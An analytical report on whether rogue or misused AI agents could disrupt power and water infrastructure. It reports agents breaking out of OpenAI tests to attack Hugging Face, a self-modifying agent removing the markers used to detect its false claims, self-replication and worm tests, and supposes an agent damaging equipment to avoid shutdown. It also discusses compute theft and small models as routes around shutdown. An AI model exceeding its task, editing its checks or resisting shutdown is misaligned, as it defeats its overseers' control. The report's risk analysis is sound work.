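Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He said they communicated because their training had rewarded communication, and the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the attack a case of negligence and rejected the idea that a super-capable AI had gone rogue.

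There is good evidence that OpenAI was negligent. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the protections on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included some collaboration, which partly supports Misra, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this.

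Misra's explanation is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI instructed the agents to use one specific flaw, but they broke into another company. If their training produced that behaviour, it gave them a disposition that their developer did not want, which is what Amodei means by misalignment. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and traced the behaviour back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

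Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also combine the two views in a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 contributors. They describe behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control, and say developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. OpenAI's later findings about July fit their statement well.

The two readings have different implications for infrastructure. If careless testing is most of the problem, these incidents should become rare as companies isolate their tests and monitor them more closely. The danger to a utility would then come mainly from agents that it or its contractors had given too much access. An agent might shut something down by mistake, and staff would restore it. The evidence so far is compatible with this reading, since AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside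 testing.

If the agents' disposition is most of the problem, better test environments will only delay the trouble. More capable models would cross boundaries more often, in ordinary use as well as in tests, and the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra in AISI's simulation fits that pattern. Cloud companies, telephone networks and software suppliers would be the most likely targets, because their computing power and access would help with almost any task. An agent could also harm power and water companies without targeting them, if they installed software it had tampered with for another purpose.

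No investigation has yet found an AI that set out to cut off a public service. According to IBTimes UK, US homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin said after the November outages that an unnamed contact in the technology industry suspected a superintelligence, but Mullin himself was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks.

The 2026 incidents make it reasonable to expect more break-ins that nobody ordered. They are much weaker evidence that an agent would deliberately cause a blackout, because the agents' reasons for attacking came almost entirely from their assigned tasks. Evidence that agents had damaged equipment to avoid being shut down would be much more worrying, because an agent could have that motive whatever its task, and attacking the power or communications of the people trying to stop it might help it avoid shutdown.

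## Whether an AI that rewrites and copies itself could be stopped

An attack that defenders can end within a few days is unlikely to bring down a society, so the forecast of civilisation-scale harm depends on AI agents surviving attempts to shut them down. Rewriting their code, improving their tools or running on a better model might help them survive. They would also have to copy themselves to other machines to keep running after the original ones are shut down.

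### Malware that rewrites its own code

Malware that uses AI to rewrite itself exists, but the best-known examples were experiments. In June 2025 Google's security researchers found PROMPTFLUX, a program designed to use Google's AI model, Gemini, to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. One variant's instructions called for a complete rewrite every hour. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the program's developer had switched off the self-updating function and limited how often it could contact Gemini, which suggests that it was still a test. PROMPTFLUX could not break into a device or a network.

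PromptLock, the "first AI-powered ransomware", was an academic project by researchers at New York University. ESET (2025) found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, but had not seen the program in any real attack. ESET learned who had written it two days after announcing the discovery, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The researchers' paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), reports that the prototype could use modest open-weight models to search a computer, encrypt its files and write a tailored ransom note. It could not stay on a machine for long or spread to others.

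The first malware that Google saw querying an AI model in a real operation was much simpler. In 2025 a hacking group backed by the Russian government used this malware, called PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL sent fixed requests to an open-weight model, which generated commands for collecting documents, and ran those commands without checking them.

Later examples are more capable. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two programs, used against Ukrainian organisations, that hide among AI-written filler. One checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. The filler seems to have been added before the programs were released, so it isn't self-modification in the field.

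PROMPTSPY, an Android program described in the same report, is more relevant to survival. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and uses the reply to decide where to tap. If the owner tries to uninstall it, PROMPTSPY covers the uninstall button with an invisible layer that blocks the touch. Its operators can also change its Gemini account and control server while it is running, so blocking one of them may not stop it.

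In November 2026 Google reported an AI agent that found and attacked software flaws without a human in the loop, which Google had not seen attackers do before. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server on which the agent compared web applications before and after a security fix, worked out what the flaw had been, then wrote and launched an attack. A year earlier Juraj Jánošík, ESET's head of AI, had told Transformer that "we are far from a standalone AI model" able to act without a person giving it a purpose. That was still true of this agent, which someone had to set up and give a purpose, but it then needed much less help than the malware of 2025.

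Rewriting its own code does little to hide malware from security software that looks for suspicious behaviour, because ransomware has to open and encrypt many files however its code is written. *Ransomware 3.0* recommends monitoring access to sensitive files, and also connections to AI models, which are an extra sign to look for. Google found that the agent programs attackers use today are fast at the expense of stealth and leave recognisable traces, though it expects them to become stealthier. Self-rewriting malware would be a nuisance for defenders, but nothing found so far suggests it would be impossible to remove.

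### Agents that improve their own tools

An agent that rewrites its tools could become better at attacking as well as harder to recognise. A well-known experiment in this kind of self-modification is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper of the same name. The system scores each new version on programming tasks, keeps those that work, and chooses what to modify next from the versions it has kept.

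The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step in which the agent reviewed proposed solutions, but the underlying model stayed the same.

These are large gains, but newer models have since scored well above 50% on SWE-bench without rewriting themselves, so better tools seem to matter less than a better model. The experiment also provided tasks with quick and reliable scores, which an agent loose on the internet would lack. An attacking agent would have to try its changes on real networks, where a failure might alert the owner.

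When Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop making false claims about having used its tools, one version removed the markers they relied on to detect those claims. Safeguards written into an agent's own program are therefore of limited use if the agent can edit that program. Developers need safeguards the agent cannot reach, such as monitoring by the company whose computers run the model.

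### AI that improves its successors

AI now does much of the work of building AI. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a later post, it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised this work, and the company has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

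Those findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would take 74% as long, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Some of the work is also waiting for large training runs, which can't go much faster without more processors.

This process could make the first escaped AI more dangerous. But an escaped AI would find it very hard to repeat the process on stolen machines, because somebody would probably notice the electricity and processors that training uses.

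However, AI researchers also find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model. That would make escape easier, because a smaller model can run on many more computers.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI has tested the separate skills that a model would need to replicate, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a working copy. The success rate of leading models rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. However, the tasks were simplified, and models had more trouble setting up copies that would last than getting hold of a machine. A model that succeeds at the separate tasks may still be unable to complete all of them in a row.

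*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test that combined the steps. Models were asked to break into vulnerable test machines, find login details there and start a working copy of an AI with the same tools and instructions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 33% of attempts while running on a single data-centre processor. Anthropic's older Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in none.

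Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it was copying a Qwen model rather than itself. A commercial model's parameters normally stay on its developer's servers, where the model cannot read them. To replicate, it would have to steal its own parameters or use an open-weight model as its successor, which would be less capable than the original.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one run in which an AI-driven worm spread from one machine to 27 others over five generations, as its copies made further copies. On three machines with recently disclosed flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). With tools to help it install itself, it set up a working copy on 88% of the machines it broke into.

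An outbreak grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. If 33% of attacks succeed, a copy that attacks four suitable machines produces about 1.3 new copies on average, so the outbreak grows. If each copy finds only two such machines, the average falls to 0.66 and the outbreak dies out.

Suitable machines were easy to find in these tests. On the internet, a copy would have to find machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. If one vulnerable machine in 100 were powerful enough (an invented figure), a copy with a 33% success rate would have to attack about 300 of them to produce one new copy, unless it could identify the powerful ones in advance. Every failed attack would give defenders another chance to notice it.

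### How much computing power a swarm needs

Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, thinks this need for powerful machines is an important weakness. (He is not the Robert Lee of Dragos.) He told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep going, whereas an AI swarm needs models and the processors to run them. The provider of a commercial model can monitor what the swarm does and cut it off. Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model, but the attacker still has to pay for computers. Lee said this gives defenders a clear means of control that they have never had over botnets.

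The size of the leading models supports him. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. A typical data-centre processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them would barely hold the model, and a 14th would leave some room for the text it is working on. A hijacked router or security camera has far too little memory. A gaming computer might have 16 gigabytes on its graphics card, so one copy would need 63 such computers.

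Those 63 computers could each hold a slice of the model, which is roughly the arrangement that Dubber and Lazar expect to make a rogue weapon so hard to remove. But each token would have to pass through all 63 computers in turn. If every handover took 20 milliseconds, the delays alone would add up to about 1.3 seconds per token, and an agent writing a million tokens would need around 15 days. Each agent would be slow, but many could use the same chain at once, so the swarm could still get a lot done.

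An attacker could get around this by using a smaller model. Qwen3.6-27B takes up 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or about 14 if compressed to half a byte, which would just fit on that gaming computer. On the test by Air and colleagues, it did as well as GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI. However, breaking into simple test machines is much easier than defeating a national grid operator's defences. For now, an attacker has to choose between a model that can run almost anywhere and one that can attack the hardest targets. This trade-off will shrink as small models improve.

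An AI could also steal capacity in data centres. Google's incident responders dealt with several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into a company's cloud account to use its processors and AI models, according to Help Net Security. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per processor, the 14 processors needed to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model cost about $1,000 a day, so a theft of $100,000 a day could run about 100 copies from one victim's account.

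The attacker can also open accounts with AI companies or buy access from criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers linked to China using software that spreads their use of commercial models across many accounts, which makes it harder to spot. One group tried a tool that supposedly registers premium accounts automatically, gets past the checks and cancels them straight away.

Underground shops now resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt, so one attempt on each of 500 networks would cost between $5,000 and $1.25 million. A state could afford anything in that range, and the lower figure is within reach of an extortion gang.

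Malware that relies on a company's AI models can still lose access to them. A botnet that used stolen login details to make millions of requests to AI models was cut off after about 24 hours, when someone revoked the logins. Attackers can move on to other accounts, but they have to keep finding them, and a sudden bill for $100,000 is hard for a company to overlook. Cutting off access also depends on someone noticing the activity, and OpenAI took days to notice what its own agents were doing in July.

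Lee's argument is weaker if the AI doesn't run on the machines it hijacks. A hundred copies in data centres could direct millions of routers and office computers that each run only a small, conventional program, much as criminals direct botnets today. The internet takeover Amodei describes could work like this, and it would need far less computing power than running a model on every machine.

Defenders could still cut off the copies in the data centres. The hijacked machines would then stop receiving new methods, and defenders could clean them up like any other botnet. But the machines would still carry out orders they had already received, such as an instruction to wipe their disks at midnight. Dependence on computing power therefore limits the damage on the first day less than it limits how long an AI can keep adapting. The limit on adapting matters a great deal for civilisation-scale harm,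 because an attacker would probably have to keep interfering with repairs for months.

### RAND's exercise on stopping a rogue AI

Even if an uncontrolled AI could exist only on certain kinds of computer, someone would have to decide which ones to switch off. RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how a government might make that decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and most of the others were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour sessions.

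Each run had two turns. In the first, participants learned of a massive cyberattack by an unknown attacker on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The scenario included 26 deaths in Los Angeles, disruption across the United States, and reports of similar attacks in other countries. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents were responsible and that nobody controlled them. The agents had spread through systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

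The participants' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

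A government that mobilised against China could hardly ask for its cooperation in the same week, so blaming the wrong attacker could do serious harm. Even uncertainty about the attacker would give the AI more time to spread. Participants therefore suggested measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

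In all four runs, participants wanted to turn off the equipment at greatest risk and leave the rest running, but they didn't know which equipment that was or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Such a shutdown would require help from the many companies that make and operate the equipment, some of them abroad. Some participants wanted off switches physically built into machines, in case the AI had taken over the software. In two runs, participants raised concerns about security and civil rights. These seem justified, since a switch that lets a government turn off every vehicle or pump remotely would be an attractive target for hackers.

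Fighting the AI directly looked no easier. Participants' suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet links they needed to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

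The exercise tests how people might respond to such an attack and gives no evidence about how likely one is. Smith and colleagues wrote the AI's worldwide spread and its control of physical equipment into the scenario, so nobody had to explain how it would get enough processors. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, partly because the scenario assumed the AI already had this reach and control.

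The participants' failure to find a shutdown plan is better evidence, though not conclusive. Two-thirds of them were not officials, they had not prepared, and a real meeting could call on staff from the agencies concerned. But they included former deputy secretaries and other senior appointees, who would probably have known about any well-rehearsed plan.

If Lee is right, a real government would have fewer targets than the participants did. It could start with the data centres and cloud companies that have suitable processors, and there are far fewer of those than there are vehicles, robots and pumps. It would still need cooperation from other countries and a way to tell the AI's activity from that of legitimate customers. Turning off a whole data centre would also cut off any hospital or bank that relied on it.

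Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, examined more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). They included electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. He concluded that existing tools might not be effective against an AI that had already spread around the world. The first two measures could also cause much of the disruption a government would be trying to prevent, so the government would have a strong reason to act while the AI was still confined to a few data centres.

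## Whether breaking into networks leads to physical damage

Even an AI that nobody could shut down would have to disrupt pumps, valves or circuit breakers to cut off water or power. Most of the forecasts assume that it could do this once inside an operator's network. Human attackers have been trying to do the same since the 2000s. They have succeeded several times, but usually after months or years of preparation, and the blackouts they caused lasted only hours.

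### Why an office network is not a plant

An intruder who has taken over a water company's office computers still has to get into the network that runs the plant to stop the water supply. Careful operators allow very few connections between the two networks, and some install devices that can physically carry data only out of the plant. Other operators have connections they have forgotten about, or controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, so an intruder can bypass the office computers.

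The equipment also differs from site to site, and two waterworks can use the same controller for different jobs. Changing a stored number from 40 to 80 might double the speed of a pump at one and do nothing at the other, because their engineers wrote different programs and attached different machines. An intruder who doesn't know the plant can still cause trouble by changing numbers at random or locking the staff out, but can't count on any particular result.

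Plants where an accident could kill people usually have independent safety systems. A separate computer monitors for dangerous pressures or temperatures and shuts the process down if needed, whatever the main controllers are doing. Some protections don't use a computer at all, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. An intruder will therefore find it much harder to cause an explosion than a stoppage. Safety systems can even make a stoppage easier to cause, since many of them respond to confusing signals by shutting the plant down, but an orderly shutdown usually leaves little to repair.

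Staff can also run many plants by hand, turning valves and closing breakers on site, if the company has kept the hand controls and enough people who know how to use them. A town with five pumping stations might manage this for weeks. A company with hundreds of unstaffed sites could not send somebody to each one, and a national grid would be far harder to run without live readings than a waterworks.

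### What past attacks achieved

Five attacks show how these barriers have worked in practice.

| Attack | Preparation | Physical result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Several years | Wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | At least six months | Cut power to about 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours |
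| Ukraine, December 2016 | Probably months | Cut power to part of Kyiv | About an hour |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Reportedly about three years | Caused two emergency shutdowns | The plant restarted, with no known damage |
| Poland, December 2025 | Months at one of the sites | Cut remote control of about 30 wind and solar sites | No loss of power |

Of these, only Stuxnet destroyed the machines that did the plant's main work. Its makers knew Natanz in great detail and had their replica to practise on. While the centrifuges were failing, Stuxnet displayed recordings of normal readings, so the staff had no reason to step in. Iran went on enriching uranium despite the damage.

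In Ukraine in 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers and ruined communications equipment to slow the recovery. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours, but the companies took months to get their control systems working normally.

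The 2016 attack used malware that could send commands to grid equipment by itself, which makes it the closest early example of an automated attack on a grid. It caused a shorter blackout than the 2015 attack. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective devices so that engineers would damage the equipment when they restored the power, but that a mistake in the malware stopped them. If he is right, restoring power by hand is less of a safeguard than the 2015 attack suggests.

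The attackers at the Saudi plant put their malware in the safety system. Without that protection, an accident could have killed people. Instead, a fault in the malware made the system shut the plant down. Staff treated the first shutdown, in June 2017, as an equipment problem and discovered the intrusion only after a second shutdown in August.

Both of these attacks seem to have fallen short because of errors that the attackers might have caught with better testing. An AI that writes more reliable code could remove some of those errors, but it would still need something realistic to test the code on. Testing it in a working plant is risky because staff may notice a failed attempt, and the attackers in the Saudi case were lucky to get a second chance.

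The best precedent for an attack on many small sites is the December 2025 attack in Poland. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, reported in January 2026 that attackers had struck more than 30 wind and solar farms on 29 December, along with a power station that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The attackers ruined some of the farms' control equipment, and grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the power station, where the attackers had spent months in the network, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data.

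This record leaves out attacks that victims kept secret or never noticed, and it can't show what states are holding back for a war. It is better evidence of how much effort physical damage has required. In 2015 the attackers spent at least six months in the companies' networks to cause a blackout of at most six hours.

### The water systems and the British power plant

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that the effects included flooding and loss of pressure. Even a brief loss of pressure can be a health risk because it may let untreated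 groundwater seep into the pipes.

CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July 2026. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and some ran equipment by hand for a sustained period, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

The attackers used much the same method each time, locking staff out of controllers that were reachable from the internet. This worked at many sites without much knowledge of any of them, but it had fairly little effect at most. If only one of the roughly 30 systems in Minnesota lost a treatment plant, that is about 3% of them.

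US officials reportedly suspect Iranian hackers of the Minnesota attack, and two groups with links to Iran have claimed it, but the FBI named nobody in its public notice. In April, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF, 2026) had already warned that hackers linked to Iran were attacking exposed industrial controllers.

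According to IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026), a July update to that warning reported that the hackers had disabled safety shutdown and alarm functions at one confirmed American victim, so unsafe conditions could develop without anyone knowing. This is worse than a lockout because staff who see normal readings don't know that they need to take over by hand. The hackers seem to have altered the ordinary controllers rather than a separate safety system like the one in Saudi Arabia.

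Also in July, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that it had no noticeable effect on the country's power supply. It was reportedly the first time foreign hackers had completely shut down a British generator (LBC, *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*). A government source called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" (Business Today, *Landmark hit*).

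The plant was offline for much longer than either Ukrainian blackout lasted, but other generators made up for its lost output. A grid is designed to keep running when it loses a power plant, so to cause a blackout an attacker would need to disable many plants, or the lines and substations that carry their power.

Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI, so attackers apparently disrupted poorly protected water systems in several states without much help from it. AI might let them attack more sites or do more damage at each.

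### Where attackers have used AI

The clearest case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation, most of them malicious programs that AI had written, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

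After getting into the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude to gather information about it. Within hours, Claude found a server that linked the office to the plant's operational technology. Without having been told anything about industrial systems, Claude identified the server's function, classified it as a valuable target and looked for a way in. Its attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the plant.

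The attacker seems to have had no earlier plan to target industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of it. Claude supplied the background knowledge and suggested that the server was worth attacking. This matters because many criminals who break into utilities presumably never notice that they are close to reaching the pumps. But finding an entry point to a plant is the easiest part of the attack, and this attacker did not get past an ordinary login page.

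Dragos concluded that AI had added no new industrial abilities and had mainly saved time. It also said it had not yet seen real attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has little commercial reason to understate the danger. But the intrusion took place in early 2026, and models have improved a lot since then.

In August, American authorities warned of a second case, in which unnamed attackers were using AI to write software that attacks a very common family of Siemens controllers (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The software is disguised as an ordinary monitoring tool. The controller models at risk include some that handle safety functions, and the industries most affected include energy, water, chemicals and food.

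The agencies think the attackers are probably studying particular sites and preparing to disrupt them later. They say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such software. This is a strong statement, and the agencies can see the attackers' tools, but they don't give a measurement of the time saved. They report no damage from this campaign so far. The Monterrey case was similar, with good evidence that the attackers used AI but no physical harm.

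### Tests on simulated plants

AISI's Cooling Tower cyber range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed the seven-step range in the same way.

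In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had then become the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Like AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower was small and undefended. The office network that stopped the earlier models is also becoming less of an obstacle. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated office network in every completed run, though no staff were trying to stop them.

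The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a more realistic test on physical equipment. It built a model factory in a Virginia laboratory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. It told the AI models which parts of the network were in bounds but gave them no documents about the plant. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. In the last test, it reports, one model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

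In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. In another, it found that one system had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. It also found that it could send these devices real commands while showing operators false readings.

The models needed a person's approval before taking any physical action, so the attack was not fully autonomous. Firewalls and other defences slowed them but often failed to stop them. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run an equipment setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models mostly relied on weaknesses that a skilled engineer could also have used. Booz Allen sells security services, and a laboratory has no night-shift operators who might notice something odd. Still, this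 is the best public evidence that AI can figure out how an unfamiliar plant works by itself.

The security company Frenos tested planning in much larger numbers. It ran 16,980 tests on ten models, and three leading models produced workable attack plans in about 90% of attempts. That 90% figure covers only a small share of the tests. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* lists 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 runs in a simulator. If Frenos divided the planning attempts equally, each model made about 250.

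Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an Italian account of the study, explains that Frenos told the models about the target, the access they already had, the actions available and the goal. The models had to put the steps in order, which takes skill, but an attacker usually spends most of the preparation gathering the kind of information Frenos supplied. The models also sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have.

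The results varied widely between models:

| Models | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 89.5% to 92.9% |
| Three other commercial models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Some of the low scores may reflect refusals to help rather than a lack of skill. The 36.2% figure is more worrying than it looks, because an attacker can query an open-weight model repeatedly. If attempts were independent, three would produce at least one workable plan about 74% of the time. They probably aren't, since a model that misunderstands a plant may do so every time. The attacker would also have to tell the workable plans from the bad ones, which Frenos had a simulator to do.

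### Whether AI can replace knowledge of the site

An attack on a plant requires general technical knowledge, such as how a breaker works or what a controller's manual contains. AI already supplies this well, as the Monterrey attacker found. The attack also requires knowledge of the particular plant, such as which valve feeds which tank and what else stops if a certain pump stops.

Attackers still need the second kind, but AI can make it much easier to get. Plants keep drawings and controller programs on their computers, and an AI that gets inside can read them far faster than a person. Suppliers hold the same sort of information about many plants. In August 2026 attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* quotes Denis Calderone of the security company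 Suzu Labs, who says the stolen material includes product diagrams and the configurations of individual customers. He worries that attackers will give it to an AI model that lacks safeguards and have the model make tools for those systems.

AI could greatly reduce the time needed to prepare these attacks. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a team of specialists needed two months to prepare an attack on one plant, it would need nearly 17 years to prepare for 100. An AI that needed a day per plant would take 100 days, or less if many agents worked at once. The shortage of specialists has probably been one of the main limits on attacks of this kind, and AI could remove that limit.

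Testing is harder to speed up. Drawings go out of date, valves stick, and someone may have set a motor to local control, as in Booz Allen's laboratory. A model in a laboratory can try something else, but in a working plant a failed attempt might trip the equipment or alert the staff. An attacker who wanted to strike 100 plants at once would have little time for second attempts, though 50 plants would still stop if half the attempts failed. Unreliable methods are most a problem for an attacker who needs to stop a particular plant, or to do lasting damage rather than trigger a shutdown.

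### Whether one method could work everywhere

An attacker could also choose equipment that is the same everywhere, but this would only partly avoid the problem, because plants with identical controllers can still differ. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo says attackers target Siemens controllers because they are ubiquitous and often exposed to the internet. Locking staff out works the same way at every site, but in Minnesota and Poland it had a limited effect on service at most sites. To flood a particular street or wreck a particular turbine, an attacker would still need to know what each controller was attached to.

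The hackers who attacked French supermarkets in October 2026 apparently needed to know very little about each shop, because food spoils in any freezer that warms up. They may not have used AI.

Equipment that manufacturers sell in large numbers and manage remotely, such as solar inverters, home batteries and car chargers, is probably the infrastructure most like those freezers. Turning off any one unit has much the same effect, and a break-in at the manufacturer might reach all of them. Large power stations and chemical works are least like the freezers, because engineers design each one largely to order and give it its own protections. For those, an AI would have to repeat Booz Allen's exercise at one working plant after another, with staff present and without anyone's approval, and no public test has come close to that.

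Small utilities are the more likely victims in the near term. John Watters of the security company iCounter told SC Media that a typical small water utility has one person looking after everything from email to the plant's controllers. That person may be able to run the pumps by hand for a few days. If hundreds of utilities were in that position at once, very few could expect help from a specialist.

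## How many people an attack could cut off, and for how long

The harm a blackout does depends mainly on how many people lose power and for how long. In July 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published a report by Matthew van der Merwe in its *Threat Modeling* series. The report found that its $100 billion scenario, a week without power for around 100 million people, would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

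### The size of a $100 billion blackout

If 100 million people go without power for seven days, GovAI's estimate works out at about $143 per person per day. This seems reasonable because it is a little over half of normal US output, which is about $32 trillion a year, or roughly $255 per person per day. In a blackout, some work stops, some continues on generators, and some is only delayed.

The Ukrainian blackout of December 2015 cut off 225,000 customers for up to six hours, which is at most 56,000 customer-days. GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times larger. This ratio is rough. Counting customers makes it too high, because one account may serve a whole household, and assuming that everyone lost power for six hours makes it too low, because many customers got it back sooner.

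Researchers who model attacks by states usually consider much smaller ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 paper, includes a scenario in which one of the world's most capable hacking organisations wants to be able to knock out a large part of the US grid in a future crisis. About 1 million customers lose power. The attacker hopes to do billions of dollars of damage without making retaliation certain. If each customer represents 2.5 people (an assumed figure), the attack affects 2.5 million people, a fortieth as many as in GovAI's scenario. At $143 per person per day, the outage would have to last between five and six days to cost $2 billion.

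### How a blackout spreads

An attacker could cut off 100 million people without disabling every substation that serves them, because a failure in one part of a grid can cascade to others. A grid stores very little electricity, so operators have to match supply to demand from second to second. When a major power line fails, the lines that take on its load may overheat, and automatic protection then disconnects them too. Power stations also disconnect automatically if supply and demand differ too much, which makes the shortage worse.

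In August 2003 a cascading power failure, not caused by an attack, spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Power lines in Ohio sagged into trees on a hot afternoon, and the local operators did not realise how serious the problem was because their alarm software had failed. The final collapse took about seven minutes. More than 500 generating units shut down and about 50 million people lost power.

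It is much easier to black out a large area than to keep it blacked out. Protection systems disconnect grid equipment to prevent damage. This helps a blackout spread, but it also limits how long the blackout lasts, because equipment disconnected in time survives and engineers can bring it back into service within hours or days.

The continental United States has three main grids, covering the east, the west and most of Texas, which also limits how far a blackout can spread. The links between them carry a limited, controlled amount of power, so a collapse in one does not normally bring down the others. Knake, in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, says the eastern grid serves roughly half the country. The 100 million people GovAI refers to could therefore all be on the same grid, but a national blackout would require three separate collapses.

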